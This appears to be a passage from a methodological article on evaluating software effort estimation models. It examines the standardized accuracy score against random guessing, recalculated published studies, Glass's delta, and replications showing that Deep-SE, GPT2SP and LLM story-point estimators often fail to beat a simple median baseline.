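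If all outcomes are identical, guessing makes no errors and SA is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. This can happen with story points when a test set is small and a team gives most of its tasks the same number. Nearly identical outcomes are also a problem. If 19 of 20 tasks have 3 points and one has 5, guessing misses by 0.2 points on average, and a model with an MAE of 0.5 points has an SA of −150%. The raw MAE is more informative in such cases.

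### Where the guesses come from

Random guessing in the 2012 procedure draws from the outcomes that the model is supposed to forecast, so it uses information that no real forecaster could have. Shepperd and MacDonell compare guessing to the random walk, the naive forecast for time series, but the comparison is loose in this respect because the random walk forecast repeats the latest value and so uses only past data.

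The difference matters when projects change over time. Suppose a team's past tasks took 2, 4 and 6 days and its next three take 12, 14 and 16. A forecaster with an MAE of 4 days on the new tasks can get very different scores:

| Source of the guesses | MAE of guessing | SA of the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The other new tasks | 2.7 days | −50% |
| The past tasks | 10 days | 60% |

The forecaster has anticipated most of the change, yet the usual SA is negative because the random guesses are drawn from the new tasks, which are long. Someone who forecast the median of the past tasks, 4 days, would have an MAE of 10 days and an SA of −275%. The limits of 0 and 50% do not apply because they assume that past and future cases come from the same distribution.

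Some studies mix the two sources. *Agile Effort Estimation* draws its random guesses from all remaining cases but calculates its mean and median baselines from past tasks only. This gives random guessing an advantage over the other two baselines, but the advantage will be small if the tasks hardly change over time.

Drawing the random guesses from the test outcomes still has advantages. It works for human experts, who often give estimates without a defined set of past projects, and it lets a reviewer calculate SA from the forecasts and outcomes alone. The score also does not depend on how a researcher divided the data into past and future. But for a model that a company would train on old projects and use on new ones, a baseline drawn from the old projects is the fairer comparison.

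### Forecasting the median or the mean

SA also favors forecasts of the median, because it is based on the MAE. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that forecasting the median of the possible outcomes minimizes expected absolute error, while forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) proves the result for the mean by showing that the expected squared error of any other forecast is larger by the square of its distance from the mean.

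Gneiting illustrates the consequences with 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician", who knows how the simulation works, forecasts the true mean for each day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The pessimist has the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, but the statistician has a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. When the statistician forecasts the median for each day instead, the statistician's MAE falls to 0.86. SA ranks forecasters on the same data in the same order as the MAE, so it would also put the pessimist ahead of the statistician who forecasts the mean.

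The effect is usually smaller for software projects, but it matters for budgets. Jørgensen describes a hypothetical project with a lognormal effort distribution, for which the mean is 236 hours, the median 209 and the most likely value 162. If the same project could run many times, these three forecasts would have the following results:

| Forecast | MAE | SA | Expected shortfall over ten such projects |
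|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 209 hours | 90.5 hours | 31% | 270 hours |
| Mean, 236 hours | 93.3 hours | 29% | 0 |
| Most likely value, 162 hours | 99.2 hours | 24% | 740 hours |

The median has the best SA, but a company that adds up ten median forecasts should expect to need 270 hours more than it has planned. Only the mean gives an unbiased total, so a skill score based on squared errors is a better guide when forecasts will be added up.

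Jørgensen points out that people produce different kinds of estimate. Ordinary regression aims at the mean, several large public projects take the median as their planned effort, and developers who are asked for an estimate may well give the most likely value. SA therefore partly measures which kind of estimate someone gave. Shepperd and MacDonell themselves argue that a regression that minimizes squared errors shouldn't be judged by a very different measure. They make this argument about the MMRE, but it also applies, less strongly, to the MAE.

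### The case for guessing

Shepperd and MacDonell knew that other researchers had used the mean or the median as a baseline. They preferred random guessing because it is simpler and more general, requires no parameters, and suits any kind of forecasting method. It also gives them their significance test. They did not intend a positive SA as proof that a method is good. They ask first whether a method beats guessing, then whether its advantage over a rival could be due to chance, and finally whether that advantage is large enough to matter in practice.

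Random guessing is a useful minimum standard because a model that fails to beat it on a reasonably large and stable data set has a serious problem. Even a constant forecast would usually have done better. Beating random guessing is much less informative. A constant forecast normally does so, though it isn't a prediction system by Shepperd and MacDonell's definition, which requires using information about the case in question. Some trained models that beat guessing have later failed to beat the median.

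The argument about parameters is also fairly weak. The median is a single number that anyone can find by sorting past cases, and it is no harder to use with human estimates than with a model. The significance test is a better argument, but a small change would make it stricter. A researcher can shuffle the model's forecasts among the projects, instead of replacing them with random outcomes, and see how often a random order does as well as the real one. A constant forecast can never pass this test, because shuffling identical numbers changes nothing. In the worked example, the model's forecasts have an average MAE of 53.6 days when shuffled, compared with 18 days in the real order. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders have an MAE that low, the real order and the one that swaps the two identical forecasts of 15 days.

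## Published estimation studies recalculated against guessing

Shepperd and MacDonell applied SA to three published comparisons of estimation methods, from 1997, 2002 and 2005. Shepperd had co-written all three, and they were chosen partly to show that Shepperd was as "culpable" as anyone else in the field. They were also chosen for convenience, so they are evidence that a problem exists but not of how common it is. However, Shepperd and MacDonell remark that problems with published conclusions were "depressingly easy" to find.

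The table gives the recalculated results. Each MAE is in the effort unit of its own data set.

| Data set | Method | MAE | MMRE | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson (16 projects) | Random guessing | 283.0 | 86% | 0% |
| | Analogy | 331.6 | 99% | −17% |
| | Regression to the mean | 291.6 | 84% | −3% |
| Telecom1 (18 projects) | Random guessing | 269.2 | 237% | 0% |
| | Analogy | 136.0 | 39% | 49.5% |
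| | Stepwise regression | 124.7 | 86% | 53.7% |
| Desharnais (77 projects) | Random guessing | 4,149 | 142% | 0% |
| | Analogy | 2,265 | 52% | 45.4% |
| | Analogy with selected features | 1,794 | 46% | 56.8% |
| | Analogy with selected features and projects | 1,346 | 31% | 67.6% |

### Atkinson: two methods no better than guessing

The 2005 study tested a method called regression to the mean, which Jørgensen and colleagues had proposed two years earlier, against a form of estimation by analogy. Both methods find a similar finished project and work out how many hours it took per unit of size. The analogy method applies this rate to the new project. Regression to the mean first moves the rate towards the average, on the theory that an extreme rate is partly luck. Azzeh, Nassif and colleagues (2022), in *On the Value of Project Productivity for Early Effort Estimation*, give the adjustment as

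$$\text{adjusted rate} = p + (h - p)(1 - r)$$

where *p* is the rate of the similar project, *h* is the average rate, and *r* is the correlation between the unadjusted analogy-based rates and the actual ones in past data. If the similar project took 30 hours per unit, the average is 20 and the correlation is 0.6, the adjusted rate is 30 − 10 × 0.4 = 26 hours per unit.

On the Atkinson data, regression to the mean had an MAE 12% lower than the analogy method's, and the original study reported it as the better of the two. But random guessing, which uses the effort of a randomly drawn project as the estimate, had a lower MAE than either.

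The MAEs of 331.6 and 291.6 can be recognized as poor only by comparing them with the MAE of guessing, which is 283.0. Readers can see the problem from that comparison without calculating a percentage skill score.

The guessing baseline would also have revealed less with the wrong error measure, such as MMRE. Regression to the mean has an MMRE of 84%, slightly better than the 86.2% for guessing. A researcher comparing these figures might have concluded that the method worked a little, although 84% is far above the 56.8% that marks the best 5% of guessing runs.

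Both methods scored worse than guessing, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that neither was better. The 5% quantile of the guessing runs is 210.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 44 if the runs are normally distributed. Regression to the mean is then only a fifth of a standard deviation worse than the median guessing run (283.0), and about four in ten guessing runs do worse than it does. With 16 projects, reducing the error on one project by 138 would have raised the SA of regression to the mean to zero.

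Shepperd and MacDonell warn against judging the methods themselves on this basis. Both assumed that a project twice as large takes twice as much effort, which isn't how researchers normally do estimation by analogy. In the 2022 comparison by Azzeh and colleagues, regression to the mean had an SA of 89% on 45 industrial projects, the best of five methods. But the efforts in that data set range from 570 to 224,890 hours, so guessing was very easy to beat.

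### Telecom1: a ranking that depended on the error measure

Shepperd and Chris Schofield's 1997 study helped to make estimation by analogy popular. Shepperd (2025) describes their method in *Estimating software project effort using analogies*. Their software treated each project as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, such as size or team experience. It found the finished projects nearest to the new one and combined their actual efforts into an estimate. They estimated each project from all the others in its data set, and compared the results with stepwise regression, which selects explanatory variables one at a time. They used nine data sets with 275 projects in total, and concluded that analogy did at least as well as regression on every data set.

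On Telecom1, one of the nine, analogy had a much lower MMRE than regression (38.8% against 85.6%), but regression had a slightly lower MAE (124.7 against 136.0). Switching from MMRE to MAE is enough to reverse the ranking, without SA. SA shows that both methods removed about half the error of guessing, so this comparison, unlike the Atkinson one, was between methods that were really forecasting.

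One project affects the two measures differently. The analogy method estimated an effort of 123 for a project that took 992. The miss of 869 makes up more than a third of the method's total absolute error over the 18 projects. But its relative error is only 88%, about an eighth of the total relative error, because MMRE penalizes underestimates lightly.

Regression had the opposite problem. Its median relative error was 36.2%, so at least nine projects had errors no larger than that, and the other nine must have averaged at least 135% to produce a mean of 85.6%. Errors above 100% are overestimates unless the regression gave negative estimates, which is possible. A few of these overestimates, probably on small projects, account for most of regression's poor MMRE. Analogy's median relative error was 30.4%, so the two methods' medians are much closer than their means. Analogy may well have been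 as good as regression or better for a typical project, even though its MAE was higher.

Shepperd and MacDonell compared the absolute errors of the two methods with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group of numbers tends to be larger than another. The test gave a p-value of 0.714, and they correctly concluded that they could not reliably tell the methods apart. They also say the result makes it "highly likely" that there is no difference, which doesn't follow. As Shepperd explains in the 2025 retrospective, a p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. With only 18 projects, even a fairly large difference could go undetected. Both methods also estimated the same projects, so a paired test would have been more suitable than the Mann–Whitney test.

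Another reason not to make much of the gap of 4.2 percentage points between analogy and regression is that a minor setting, the number of neighbours used in analogy, changed SA by more than that in a later study. *An Empirical Evaluation of Ensemble Adjustment Methods for Analogy-Based Effort Estimation* (Azzeh, Nassif and Minku, 2017) tested analogy on what appear to be the same 18 projects. Its SA was 41% with one neighbour, 49% with two and 51% with three. The result with two neighbours is close to the recalculated 49.5%.

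Nobody can now repeat the 1997 study exactly, because some of the data sets have disappeared from the web and the original software ran on Windows NT and 95 with components that no longer work. Shepperd admits that the two researchers had a preferred outcome, which may have influenced the analysis without their noticing. They knew in 1997 that MMRE was asymmetric but used it because everyone else did. Shepperd now calls that a weak argument and names SA as a sound alternative. The recalculation weakens the claim that analogy beat regression on Telecom1, but it does not affect the results for the other eight data sets, and Shepperd still considers analogy a competitive method.

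### Desharnais: real improvements of disputed size

In the 2002 study, Colin Kirsopp and Shepperd tried to improve estimation by analogy. Standard analogy uses every recorded feature to judge how similar two projects are, even though some are irrelevant. They had a computer search for a better subset of features, and then also for a better subset of past projects, leaving out projects that were unusual or perhaps wrongly recorded. Every version used the two nearest neighbours and gave more weight to the closer one.

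SA rose from 45.4% to 56.8% with selected features, and to 67.6% with selected features and projects. MAE and even MMRE rank the three versions in the same order. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the errors project by project, gave p-values of 0.035 and less than 0.0001 for the two improvements. The original ranking therefore holds, and SA also shows that all three versions did much better than guessing. The two refined versions scored above 50%, the most any constant forecast can reach.

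The first improvement looks less impressive beside simpler changes. Azzeh and colleagues tested 40 variants of analogy on the same data in 2017. Averaging five neighbours instead of two raised the SA from 46% to 53%. Keeping two neighbours but adjusting their efforts for the size of the new project raised it to 57%, about as much as the search for features had achieved.

None of the 40 variants came near 67.6%. That could mean that removing unhelpful projects is very effective, but a search of this kind can also produce an inflated score if it uses the projects on which researchers later test it. Shepperd warns that this can happen by accident, for example when researchers choose features using all the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

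The recalculation covers only half of the 2002 study. The study also used a set of Finnish projects, but that data set had since grown, and Shepperd and MacDonell were not confident that they could reconstruct the version from ten years earlier.

### Glass's delta

Shepperd and MacDonell used the Desharnais results to ask whether the improvements were large enough to matter. For this they turned to Glass's delta, an effect size, meaning a measure of how large a difference is rather than how surely it exists. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the control group, here random guessing:

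$$\Delta = \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{model}} - \overline{\text{MAE}}_{\text{guessing}}}{s_{\text{guessing}}}$$

A model that beats guessing has a negative delta by this formula, but the paper reports deltas without the minus sign. It classifies them using the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rough categories, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The three versions of analogy had deltas of 0.446, 0.558 and 0.664. Even the best was only a medium improvement on guessing, a result the paper calls "sobering" and mentions in its abstract.

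The formula doesn't specify which standard deviation to use. Guessing produces an error for each project and an MAE for each run. The MAEs vary much less than the individual errors because each is an average of 77 errors. The paper describes the best result as about two thirds of a standard deviation "of the accuracy statistic", which would be the MAE. But the calculation divides by 4,220 hours, which can only be the standard deviation of the individual errors. If the MAEs varied that much around their average of 4,149, their 5% quantile would be far below zero, but it is 3,556.

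This quantile also gives a rough value for the spread of the runs. In a normal distribution, the 5% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the standard deviation is about (4,149 − 3,556)/1.645 = 360 hours. Using it changes the deltas by a factor of nearly 12:

| Version of analogy | Hours better than guessing | Delta, individual errors (4,220) | Delta, guessing runs (360) |
|---|---|---|---|
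| Standard | 1,884 | 0.446 | 5.2 |
| Selected features | 2,355 | 0.558 | 6.5 |
| Selected features and projects | 2,803 | 0.664 | 7.8 |

The delta that divides by the spread of individual errors measures the improvement relative to the ordinary variation between projects, which is what Cohen's categories assume. *OSS effort estimation using software features similarity and developer activity-based metrics* (2021), a study of open-source projects, gives a general definition that also divides by the standard deviation of the control group. The delta that divides by the spread of the runs measures significance, or how unlikely a guesser would be to do as well. It grows with the number of projects even if the forecasts get no better.

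The choice of 4,220 is therefore defensible, but the "sobering" conclusion isn't. A perfect forecaster, with an MAE of zero, would have a delta of only 4,149/4,220 = 0.98. For any one data set, delta is SA multiplied by a constant (0.98 for the Desharnais data), so it adds no information about accuracy beyond SA. A method would need an SA of 81% to count as a large effect on the Desharnais data. In the 2022 study's industrial data the constant is about 0.6, so even perfect forecasts could not reach a large effect.

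Shepperd and MacDonell also used delta to compare the refined versions with standard analogy, dividing by the standard deviation of standard analogy's errors. Selecting features gave 0.177, which was statistically significant but which they dismissed as "not interesting". Selecting projects as well gave 0.345, a small effect that they considered only marginally worthwhile. But these refinements reduced the average error by 471 and 919 hours per project, or 21% and 41% of standard analogy's error, on projects that averaged about 5,000 hours. A company might well want an improvement of that size. Whether it was worth having depends on the cost of errors and of the computationally demanding search, neither of which a standard deviation measures.

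### Later papers use both versions

Azzeh and colleagues repeat the formula in their 2017 paper, with the same ambiguous description of the standard deviation. They report an SA of 46% and a delta of 4.79 for analogy with two neighbours on the 77 Desharnais projects. The 2012 figures for nearly the same method were 45.4% and 0.446, so Azzeh and colleagues must have divided by the spread of the guessing runs. That spread is about 400 hours if guessing had the same MAE as before. The best version from 2002 would then have a delta of about 7 rather than nearly 8.

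Their other results show that this delta depends on the number of projects. Analogy with two neighbours had an SA of 68% on a set of 24 projects and 67% on a set of 499, but the deltas were 3.36 and 12.78.

The paper nevertheless applied Cohen's categories, and kept any method with a positive SA and a delta above 0.5. A delta of 0.5 is only half a standard deviation better than average guessing, and about three in ten guessing runs do as well. In the Maxwell data set of 62 projects, analogy with one neighbour passed with an SA of 10% and a delta of 0.72, although the paper's own 5% threshold for that data set was an SA of 24.2%. This method and three near-identical variants were then the only candidates for combined forecasts. The combinations also had an SA of about 10%, while a method that adjusted for project size had reached 55%.

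In 2022, Azzeh and colleagues used the other version. They reported an SA of 89% and a delta of 0.54 for regression to the mean, which implies a standard deviation of about 36,000 hours. The standard deviation of the guessing runs must be below 17,000 hours, because each run averages 45 errors and no guess in that data set could miss by more than 224,320 hours, the gap between the largest and smallest project. So two papers with the same first two authors and the same formula report a delta of 12.78 for an SA of 67% and a delta of 0.54 for an SA of 89%.

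The wording of a paper also doesn't settle which version of the standard deviation it uses. *Software Development Effort Estimation Using Regression Fuzzy Models* (2019) repeats the formula and describes delta as a test of whether correct predictions are due to chance. That description is consistent with using the guessing runs, but the paper doesn't define the standard deviation further. Readers can usually work out the version from the MAE of guessing, the SA and the delta. A delta of several units almost always means that the divisor was the spread of the runs.

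*Agile Effort Estimation* avoids the problem by measuring effect size with the Vargha–Delaney statistic. This is the probability that a randomly drawn error from one method is larger than one from another, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no difference. It needs no standard deviation, and a few enormous errors can't dominate it. But it ignores how much larger one error is than another, so it doesn't show how many hours a better method would save. Shepperd now recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which researchers can calculate by bootstrapping, or resampling the projects many times to see how much the result changes. They can do the same for a difference in MAE measured in hours.

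## Experiments that add stronger baselines than guessing

The median of past cases usually beats random guessing, so a model can have a decent SA and still do worse than forecasting that median for every task. Research on models that forecast a task's story points from its text shows how much this matters in practice.

The tasks come from Jira, a program that many software teams use to track their work. A Jira entry, called an issue, has a title, a description and, in some projects, story points. The points are the team's estimate of the effort, not a record of how long the work took. A model's accuracy therefore measures how closely its predictions match the team's estimates, even if those estimates were wrong.

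### Deep-SE

In *A deep learning model for estimating story points*, Choetkiertikul, Dam and colleagues (2016) collected 23,313 issues from 16 open-source projects and used them to train and test a neural network. The network, called Deep-SE in the 2019 journal version, turns each word of an issue into a list of numbers, combines the words in reading order into a representation of the whole text, and converts this into a story-point estimate.

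"A Deep Learning Model for Estimating Story Points" compares a model called Deep-SE with random guessing and with the mean and median story points of past issues. Each of the 16 projects had its own model, trained on the oldest 60% of the project's issues, tuned on the next 20% and tested on the newest 20%. Deep-SE had a lower MAE than all three baselines on every project. Its average SA was 52.7%, compared with 36.4% for the best baseline.

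This test was stricter than SA alone because it included two constant forecasts. On these figures, Deep-SE was extracting useful information from the text.

### The replication

In *Agile Effort Estimation*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro repeated the experiment with the original code and data split. They then ran it on a newer collection of 31,960 issues from 26 projects. Twelve projects appear in both collections, so the 42 comparisons cover only 30 different projects.

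The baselines were the first results that didn't match. A neural network may give slightly different results each time it is trained, but the mean and median of the same data never change. Tawosi and colleagues could reproduce the original baseline errors only by adding 1 to every mean and median forecast. The original paper doesn't mention this addition.

Adding one point to the median forecast makes a large difference on these scales. In Appcelerator Studio, a project whose median is 5 points, it raised the forecast's MAE from 1.28 to 1.84. Deep-SE's original MAE of 1.36 was 26% lower than that of the altered baseline but 6% higher than that of the correct one.

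The code also capped story points at each project's 90th percentile, in the test data as well as the training data. This reduced the points of 68 test issues in the Data Management project. Capping the training data can be a reasonable way to limit the influence of outliers, but capping the test data removes the outcomes that are hardest to forecast. The original study's corresponding author told Tawosi and colleagues that the cap was not meant to apply to the test data.

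The table shows how the comparison with the median changed.

| Experiment | Projects where Deep-SE had the lower MAE | Projects where it was significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 16 of 16 | 14 |
| Replication, correct baselines, capped data | 8 of 16 | 4 |
| Replication, correct baselines, no cap | 6 of 16 | 2 |
| Newer collection, no cap | 10 of 26 | 4 |

The replication's main result is that Deep-SE significantly beat the median in only 8 of 42 cases. This count combines the capped results on the original data with the results on the newer collection. Without the cap, it would be 6. Deep-SE significantly beat the mean in 27 of the 42 cases.

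The faults may also have affected later work. Abadeer and Sabetzadeh found in 2021 that Deep-SE beat the baselines on 4,727 issues from a healthcare data company. Tawosi and colleagues suspect that the published code capped the data for Deep-SE but not for the baselines, which would have given Deep-SE an unfair advantage.

The count of significant wins probably makes Deep-SE look somewhat worse than it is, because Tawosi and colleagues used the unpaired Mann–Whitney test even though both methods forecast the same issues. The 2016 preprint used the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can usually detect smaller differences.

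A method can also beat a baseline on a rank test but have a higher MAE. When Tawosi and colleagues trained Deep-SE on three related projects to forecast a fourth, its errors were significantly smaller than the median's on the rank test (p = 0.006), yet its MAE was higher, 2.53 against 2.45. Deep-SE was apparently closer on more of the issues but made some larger mistakes.

Deep-SE's results are not much better when judged by MAE alone, which does not depend on the test. On the newer collection, it did worse than the median in 11 projects and equally well in five. Tawosi and colleagues suggest that similar texts often describe very different amounts of work. In their example, a team gave 1, 2, 2, 3 and 8 points to five issues about the same messaging component in one project.

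### The same model against different baselines

The newer collection shows how much the assessment of Deep-SE on a single project depends on the baseline. The last two columns give its skill score against each constant forecast.

| Project | MAE of Deep-SE | MAE of the mean | MAE of the median | Skill against the mean | Skill against the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moodle | 3.55 | 14.54 | 6.31 | 76% | 44% |
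| Talend Data Quality | 2.47 | 4.20 | 2.88 | 41% | 14% |
| Clover | 3.78 | 5.93 | 4.01 | 36% | 6% |
| Appcelerator Studio | 1.63 | 2.01 | 1.51 | 19% | −8% |
| Hyperledger Fabric | 0.86 | 1.19 | 0.67 | 28% | −28% |

On Appcelerator Studio, a researcher would report that the model was 19% better than a baseline that always predicts the mean, but 8% worse than one that always predicts the median. On Hyperledger Fabric, the model is 28% better than the mean baseline and 28% worse than the median baseline.

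The mean does especially badly on Moodle because a few issues have as many as 100 points and pull it far above the typical value. Deep-SE still has 44% less error than the median there, which is its strongest result, but this advantage is not stable. Without its initial training on unlabelled text, Deep-SE had an MAE of 5.08 on the same issues, only 19% better than the median. On the older collection of Moodle issues, without the cap, it was 20% worse than the median.

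### GPT2SP and the scores against guessing

In 2022, Fu and Tantithamthavorn proposed GPT2SP, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They reported MAEs 6% to 47% lower than Deep-SE's when they trained and tested on the same project. Tawosi and colleagues tried to reproduce these results and found an error in the code that computes the MAE. They submitted a correction, which Fu and Tantithamthavorn accepted.

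A second *Agile Effort Estimation* report gives the results with the corrected code. GPT2SP beat the median on six of the 16 original projects, and the difference was significant on three. It beat Deep-SE on six, and the difference was significant on two. The median had the lowest MAE on eight projects, GPT2SP on five and Deep-SE on three.

The report also gives the SA of every method, and all 64 values are positive. The averages over the 16 projects are:

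| Method | Average SA |
|---|---|
| Median | 41.1% |
| Deep-SE | 40.8% |
| GPT2SP | 40.5% |
| Mean | 27.4% |

The SA of the two neural networks shows that they remove about 40% of the error of random guessing. Predicting the median of past issues removes about as much without using the text. On these data, a positive SA is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about individual tasks.

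### Different guesses, different scores

Tawosi and colleagues say that the original study may also have used a different procedure for random guessing, but they don't explain the difference. The published results support this suspicion. The MAE of guessing can be calculated from any method's MAE and SA, and for a project called Bamboo it was about 2.6 points in the original study and 1.7 in the replication. Capping can only bring outcomes closer together. The original study used capped data, so its guessing MAE should have been lower if both studies used the same procedure, but it was higher in eight of the 16 projects.

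There are at least two possible reasons why random guessing had a larger error in the original study than in the replication. The code may have added a point to the random guesses, as it did to the other baselines. Or the two studies may have drawn guesses from different issues, since Choetkiertikul and colleagues describe drawing from issues "with known story points", which could mean past issues only. The larger error raised Deep-SE's score. Its original MAE of 0.74 on Bamboo gave an SA of 71%, but would have given only 56% with the replication's guesses.

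In the replication, always forecasting the median scores more than 55% on four projects. No constant forecast could score much above 50% if the random guesses came only from the test issues, so they must have included other issues. They probably came from all the issues in a project, including older ones with more varied points.

The source of the guesses matters even more when researchers train on one project and test on another. Tawosi and colleagues forecast the points of issues in Appcelerator Studio from two other projects, Aptana Studio and Moodle. Both source projects have a median of 8 points, so the median forecast was the same and had an MAE of 3.17 either way. But its SA was 39% with Aptana Studio as the source and 76% with Moodle. The guesses evidently came from the source project, and guesses from Moodle miss by much more because some of its issues have so many points.

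### Baselines that use project features

A constant forecast is still a weak baseline when researchers know something about each project, such as its size. Whigham and colleagues therefore proposed a baseline in 2015 called the Automatically Transformed Linear Model (ATLM). It converts each numerical variable to whichever form is least skewed (the original values, their logarithms or their square roots), then fits an ordinary linear regression. It has no settings to tune and no randomness, so other researchers can reproduce its results exactly. Whigham and colleagues found that it performed well on a range of project types.

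Sarro and Petrozziello proposed an alternative in 2018, Linear Programming for Effort Estimation (LP4EE). It also uses a linear formula, but chooses the weights that minimize the sum of absolute errors on past projects. This suits SA better than ordinary regression does, because SA also depends on absolute errors. In their tests, LP4EE was more accurate than ATLM in only 17% of the experiments, but it was less sensitive to how they split the data in 44% of cases, so stability is the stronger argument for it.

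Both methods need variables such as size or team experience, while Deep-SE uses only text. Choetkiertikul and colleagues cite the ATLM paper but used random forests, which average many decision trees, as their trained baseline. A researcher could still give a linear model simple features of the text, such as its length.

However, a simple trained model isn't necessarily a stronger baseline than the median. Tawosi and colleagues also tested an older method, TF/IDF-SVM, which uses an issue's words, type and software component to assign it one of the point values in the training data. On 14 of the 26 newer projects, its MAE matched the median's to two decimal places, probably because it gave nearly every issue the same number. A comparison with random guessing would not reveal this, because predicting that number every time is much more accurate than guessing.

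### A language-model estimator without a simple baseline

*An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (Bui, Dam and Hoda, 2025) describes a system in which several large language model agents discuss a task with human developers and revise their estimates until the group agrees. Two thirds of the twelve people who tried it agreed that the agents' estimates helped the group reach consensus efficiently.

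The accuracy test used a single agent, without these discussions. The agent was based on Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which Bui and colleagues trained further on past issues from each of four projects. The table gives the MAEs in story points.

| Project | Agent before further training | Agent after further training | Deep-SE | GPT2SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Management | 17.05 | 4.25 | 4.79 | 4.30 |
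| Mesos | 7.40 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Talend Data Quality | 7.13 | 5.13 | 4.22 | 5.74 |
| Usergrid | 11.30 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

After further training, the agent had the lowest error on three of the four projects, although its lead over GPT2SP on Data Management was tiny and not statistically significant. Bui and colleagues also compared the agent with a newer network called Fine-SE, but not with random guessing, the mean or the median. This omission matters because Deep-SE and GPT2SP had failed to beat the median reliably in the replications, so a model can be better than both and still be no more accurate than predicting the same value every time.

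The published figures for Usergrid show that the untrained agent did worse than random guessing. All story points in that project lie between 1 and 8, so a guess drawn from them can miss by at most 7. The agent's MAE of 11.3 therefore gives a negative SA however the points are distributed. The trained agent's MAE was 0.35, but the test covered only about 20 issues in a project with a median of 3 points. If most of those issues had 3 points, always answering 3 might have done just as well.

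### Correlation ignores scale

In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (2026), Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the language models DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano on Deep-SE's 16 projects. They scored the forecasts with two correlations, which don't measure the size of forecast errors. Pearson correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures only how well the forecasts put the tasks in order.

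The comparison model was a neural network from *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025), trained on 80% of each project's issues. The language models forecast first without any examples, and then with five issues from the project, chosen to cover its whole range of points.

| Model | Pearson, no examples | Spearman, no examples | Pearson, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
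| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Trained network | 0.32 | 0.31 | – |

DeepSeek and Kimi did better than the trained network without using any past issues from the project, which is encouraging for a team that has no past data. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini Flash-Lite are small models built for low cost, so their results are weak evidence of what the best language models can do.

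But these figures can't show whether any of the models would beat guessing on MAE. The Pearson correlation between forecasts *c* and outcomes *y* is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (c_i-\bar{c})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar{c})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. If a model adds 100 points to every forecast, its average also rises by 100 and the differences in the formula stay the same. If it multiplies every forecast by eight, both the numerator and the denominator become eight times as large. The correlation does not change in either case, though the errors may become enormous.

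In the worked example with five projects, the model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.99 with the outcomes and an SA of 76%. Confusing hours with days lowers the SA to −326% but leaves the correlation at 0.99.

A forecaster who always gives the median has no defined correlation between forecasts and outcomes, because the forecasts never vary and the formula divides zero by zero. Yet Deep-SE and GPT2SP struggled to beat this baseline.

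For squared errors, there is a simple link between correlation and skill if the forecasts have the same average and the same variance, σ², as the outcomes. The mean squared error is then

$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

Random guessing has a mean squared error of 2σ², so the skill score against guessing is exactly the correlation *r*. A model with DeepSeek's average correlation of 0.38 would remove 38% of the squared error of guessing, while always forecasting the mean would remove 50%. Even a model with the 0.45 that DeepSeek reached with five examples would do worse than forecasting the mean.

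Making the model's forecasts less extreme could improve its skill. With the best possible linear correction, its skill against the mean would be *r*², which is about 14% for a correlation of 0.38 and 20% for 0.45. This correction requires past outcomes from the same project. Absolute errors have no equally simple formula, and Shetty and colleagues do not report an MAE or SA.

The correlations show signs of problems with scale. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini Flash-Lite had lower Pearson correlations than the trained network but higher Spearman correlations, probably because they ordered the tasks fairly well but predicted the range of points in each project poorly. On Moodle, GPT-5 Nano had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 and a Pearson correlation of only 0.04. Pearson correlation can reveal such a problem when a few forecasts are far out of proportion, but not when all of them are too high by the same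 factor.

Shetty and colleagues defend correlation by arguing that story points have no fixed unit. This is reasonable if a team only wants to know which tasks are larger, but teams also add up their points to plan releases. In an example from Choetkiertikul and colleagues, a team that completes 20 points every two weeks needs ten weeks for a 100-point release. If a model gave every task twice as many points as the team would, the release would appear to need 20 weeks, even though the model's estimates would correlate perfectly with the team's.

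## Other ways to compare accuracy across projects

Business forecasters, like software researchers, need to compare accuracy across quantities of very different sizes. A company may forecast monthly sales for hundreds of products, some selling dozens of units and others thousands, and want to know which method works best overall. Some forecasters divide each error by the actual value, as the MMRE does. Others divide by the error of a naive forecast, so their measures closely resemble SA.

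### What the MMRE measures

In *What accuracy statistics really measure*, Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) use the ratio *z* = estimate/actual, which is 1 for a perfect estimate. A project's relative error is the distance between *z* and 1, and the MMRE is the average of these distances. They conclude that the MMRE measures the spread of *z* and is wrongly called a measure of accuracy. But the MMRE measures spread only if the estimates are right on average. If every estimate were twice the actual effort, *z* would always be 2 and have no spread, but the MMRE would be 100%.

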